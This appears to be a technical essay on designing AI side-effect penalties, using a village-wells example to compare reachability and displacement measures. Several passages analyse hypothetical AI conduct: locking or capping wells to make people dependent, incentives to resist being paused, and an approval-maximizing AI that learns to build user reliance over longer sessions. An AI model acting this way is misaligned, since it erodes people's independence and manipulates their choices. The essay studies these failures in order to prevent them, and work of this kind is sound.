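$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

The person chooses a plan $\pi$, and the AI chooses the messages $\sigma$ that are worst for that plan. A similar worst-case measure for the village would not count taps that the AI could shut. But it would also count wells for very little if the AI could lock them at any time. The household could guarantee itself perhaps a day's water before the AI locked them, so actually locking them would barely change the measure. A worst-case measure therefore suits an AI that can only send messages better than one that can also lock wells.

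Another quantity in the paper fits the village better. Let $V^{\text{alone}}(x)$ be the best the person could do from state $x$ with no AI involved. Oberman calls the expected value of the following difference displacement:

$$V^{\text{alone}}(x_0) - V^{\text{alone}}(x_t)$$

One such penalty measures how much worse the person could do alone from the present state than from the starting state. In the village, this penalty rises when the AI locks a well or replaces it with a tap. Oberman shows that a limit on $\varepsilon$ does not limit displacement, because capping future influence does not undo past steering. Oberman leaves open how to design a constraint that would limit displacement.

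### Reach with the AI inactive

A side-effect penalty could be one such constraint. The version below combines Oberman's comparison with the form of relative reachability. It is an illustration, and none of these papers proposes it:

$$d_H(c;b) = \sum_h \sum_g w_{h,g}\,\max\big(0,\ R_h^{\varnothing}(b;g) - R_h^{\varnothing}(c;g)\big)$$

Here $R_h^{\varnothing}(x;g)$ is the highest probability with which person $h$ can bring about outcome $g$ from state $x$ if the AI does nothing from then on. As before, $c$ is the current state, $b$ is the baseline, and the weight $w_{h,g}$ reflects how much the outcome matters. Unlike relative reachability, this penalty searches over the person's plans and keeps the AI idle, so it measures what would happen if the AI withdrew.

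Suppose the village has one well, the tap runs only if the AI pumps the water, and the AI could uncap the well. The only outcome that counts is that a household has water tomorrow, and it has a weight of 1. The table uses the stepwise baseline and no discounting.

| What the AI does | Relative reachability | People's reach if the AI carries on | People's reach with the AI inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
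| locks the well and delivers water | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| caps the well and fits its own tap | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| gives the villagers the key for good | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| delivers water and leaves the well open | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the penalty in the last column covers both ways of taking the well away. It no longer applies to handing over the key, and the AI can deliver any amount of water without penalty while the well stays open.

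With the new penalty, any $\beta$ above 900 deters the AI from locking all three wells for thirty days, whereas relative reachability requires a $\beta$ above about 60,600. Locking the last well leaves the household without water and incurs a penalty of 1. Switching a lamp on or off incurs no penalty if the villagers can switch it back themselves.

The penalty also gives the AI no reason to resist being paused. The calculation already assumes an idle AI, so a pause doesn't reduce what people can reach. The AI's task reward might still give it a reason to resist.

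The penalty depends on what counts as "inactive", which Krakovna and colleagues define as having the same effect as being turned off for that step. If a tap keeps running when the AI is off, the household can reach water without the AI, so the penalty treats the tap like a well. The AI would incur a penalty for shutting the tap later. If the tap needs the AI to pump every day, the AI incurs the penalty when it caps the well and no further penalty if it later stops pumping.

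The penalty should also treat the company that runs the AI as inactive. Otherwise the AI would incur no penalty for a lock as long as an employee had a spare key, and the villagers would depend on the company's goodwill instead of the AI's.

### Order and importance

A penalty that measures people's reach still requires a choice of which outcomes to count. The next table shows the penalty for breaking the three wells in turn, under three such choices.

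| What the penalty counts | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| drawing from each well, with a weight of 1/3 each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| having any water at home | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| value of the best water the household can fetch | 1 | 2 | 6 |

A penalty that counts each well separately ignores the order in which wells are lost, so it is no higher for losing the last well than for losing a spare. Counting only whether there is water at home protects the last well but ignores how far people walk for it.

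The last row replaces probabilities with the household's values of 9, 8, 6 and 0. It matches the rise in dependence exactly, and would do so whatever order the wells were broken in, because the value of delivered water stays at 10. It is also very close to Oberman's displacement, but it uses a different baseline and gives no credit for gains. At any $\beta$ above 150, the penalty for breaking the last well would exceed the 900 points the AI could earn, whichever well was left.

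This version still doesn't protect spare wells. It also depends on knowing what the water is worth to each household. Without such values, losing a view of an ornament could count as much as losing a drink of water. So this version needs weights, as relative reachability did, although these are easier to ask people about. A household can say how much it would mind walking to the far well, but hardly anyone could put a value on the state in which only the middle well works.

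### Modelling people

To calculate $R_h^{\varnothing}$, the AI needs to know what each person can do, such as whether they can walk to the far well. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say they have not addressed how to obtain realistic value functions for other people. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models.

More realism can create problems of its own. Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for people's mistakes, which means that too many options can reduce a person's measured power. In their formula, the best number of options is about

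$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

where $\beta_h$ is higher for people who choose more reliably. Take $\beta_h = 1$ and $\zeta = 2$, with one goal for each well. Someone who wants a particular well then picks it 58% of the time when there are three, and 73% when there are two. The sum over goals is about 1.00 with three wells and 1.07 with two, so locking a well would count as empowering the villagers. An AI that wanted to lock wells would benefit from a low estimate of the villagers' judgement.

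Oberman points out that people's unassisted skills can also fade with disuse, even if the AI has no incentive to make them fade, and the paper's loss index leaves this out. The new penalty could include it if the model predicted that villagers who get deliveries would forget how to maintain their pump. But then the penalty would apply to ordinary deliveries, including those to people who would be happy to lose that skill.

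### Whom to count

If an AI locks a family's front door at night, a burglar can no longer walk in, and the penalty would register that loss unless the burglar had a weight of zero. The designer therefore needs a rule about who is entitled to what. Heitzig and Potham expect questions about who counts as human to arise in very large settings. In the village, a more pressing question is whether to count people from the next village, who use the far well in dry years.

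Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show how much the weights can change an AI's behavior. In one example, the shortest path to an exit runs through a garden, whose owner loses 20 points whenever anyone crosses it. With a weight of 0 on the owner, the AI walks through. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third person to take the long way too. They also note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, which makes suitable weights hard to choose.

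The losses-only rule would not reward the AI for improving the owner's position. Because its baseline is the starting state, though, it can still lead the AI to interfere, as when the villagers close the well to build a school. With an inaction baseline, the new penalty avoids this when the villagers do the work themselves. But if the council asks the AI to fill in the well, the AI incurs the full penalty for carrying out a public decision.

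### Dependence that people choose

People often give up alternatives for good reasons. A household with reliable piped water may want its old well filled in because a child could fall into it. The penalty would apply to filling in this well just as it would to destroying one that people still wanted, unless the people affected could waive it.

A waiver has its own problems. Several households may share the well, and one may want to keep it. The AI would also gain from the waiver if it earned more from a village without wells, and it may have influence over the people whose permission it needs.

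Oberman gives an example of how such influence could grow. The AI's reward is the user's approval. Sending a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points now and closes 1% of the remaining gap to complete reliance, which would add 1 point of approval in every round. With a discount factor of 0.95 and reliance reset to zero between sessions, the best policy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds. It does in sessions of 16, because the later gains in approval are then just large enough to outweigh the initial loss.

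These numbers come from a deliberately simple model, but a village deals with its water supplier for much longer than 16 rounds. A waiver would be more trustworthy if the villagers gave it to somebody other than the AI or its operator, and if they could try living without the well for a while before anyone filled the well in.
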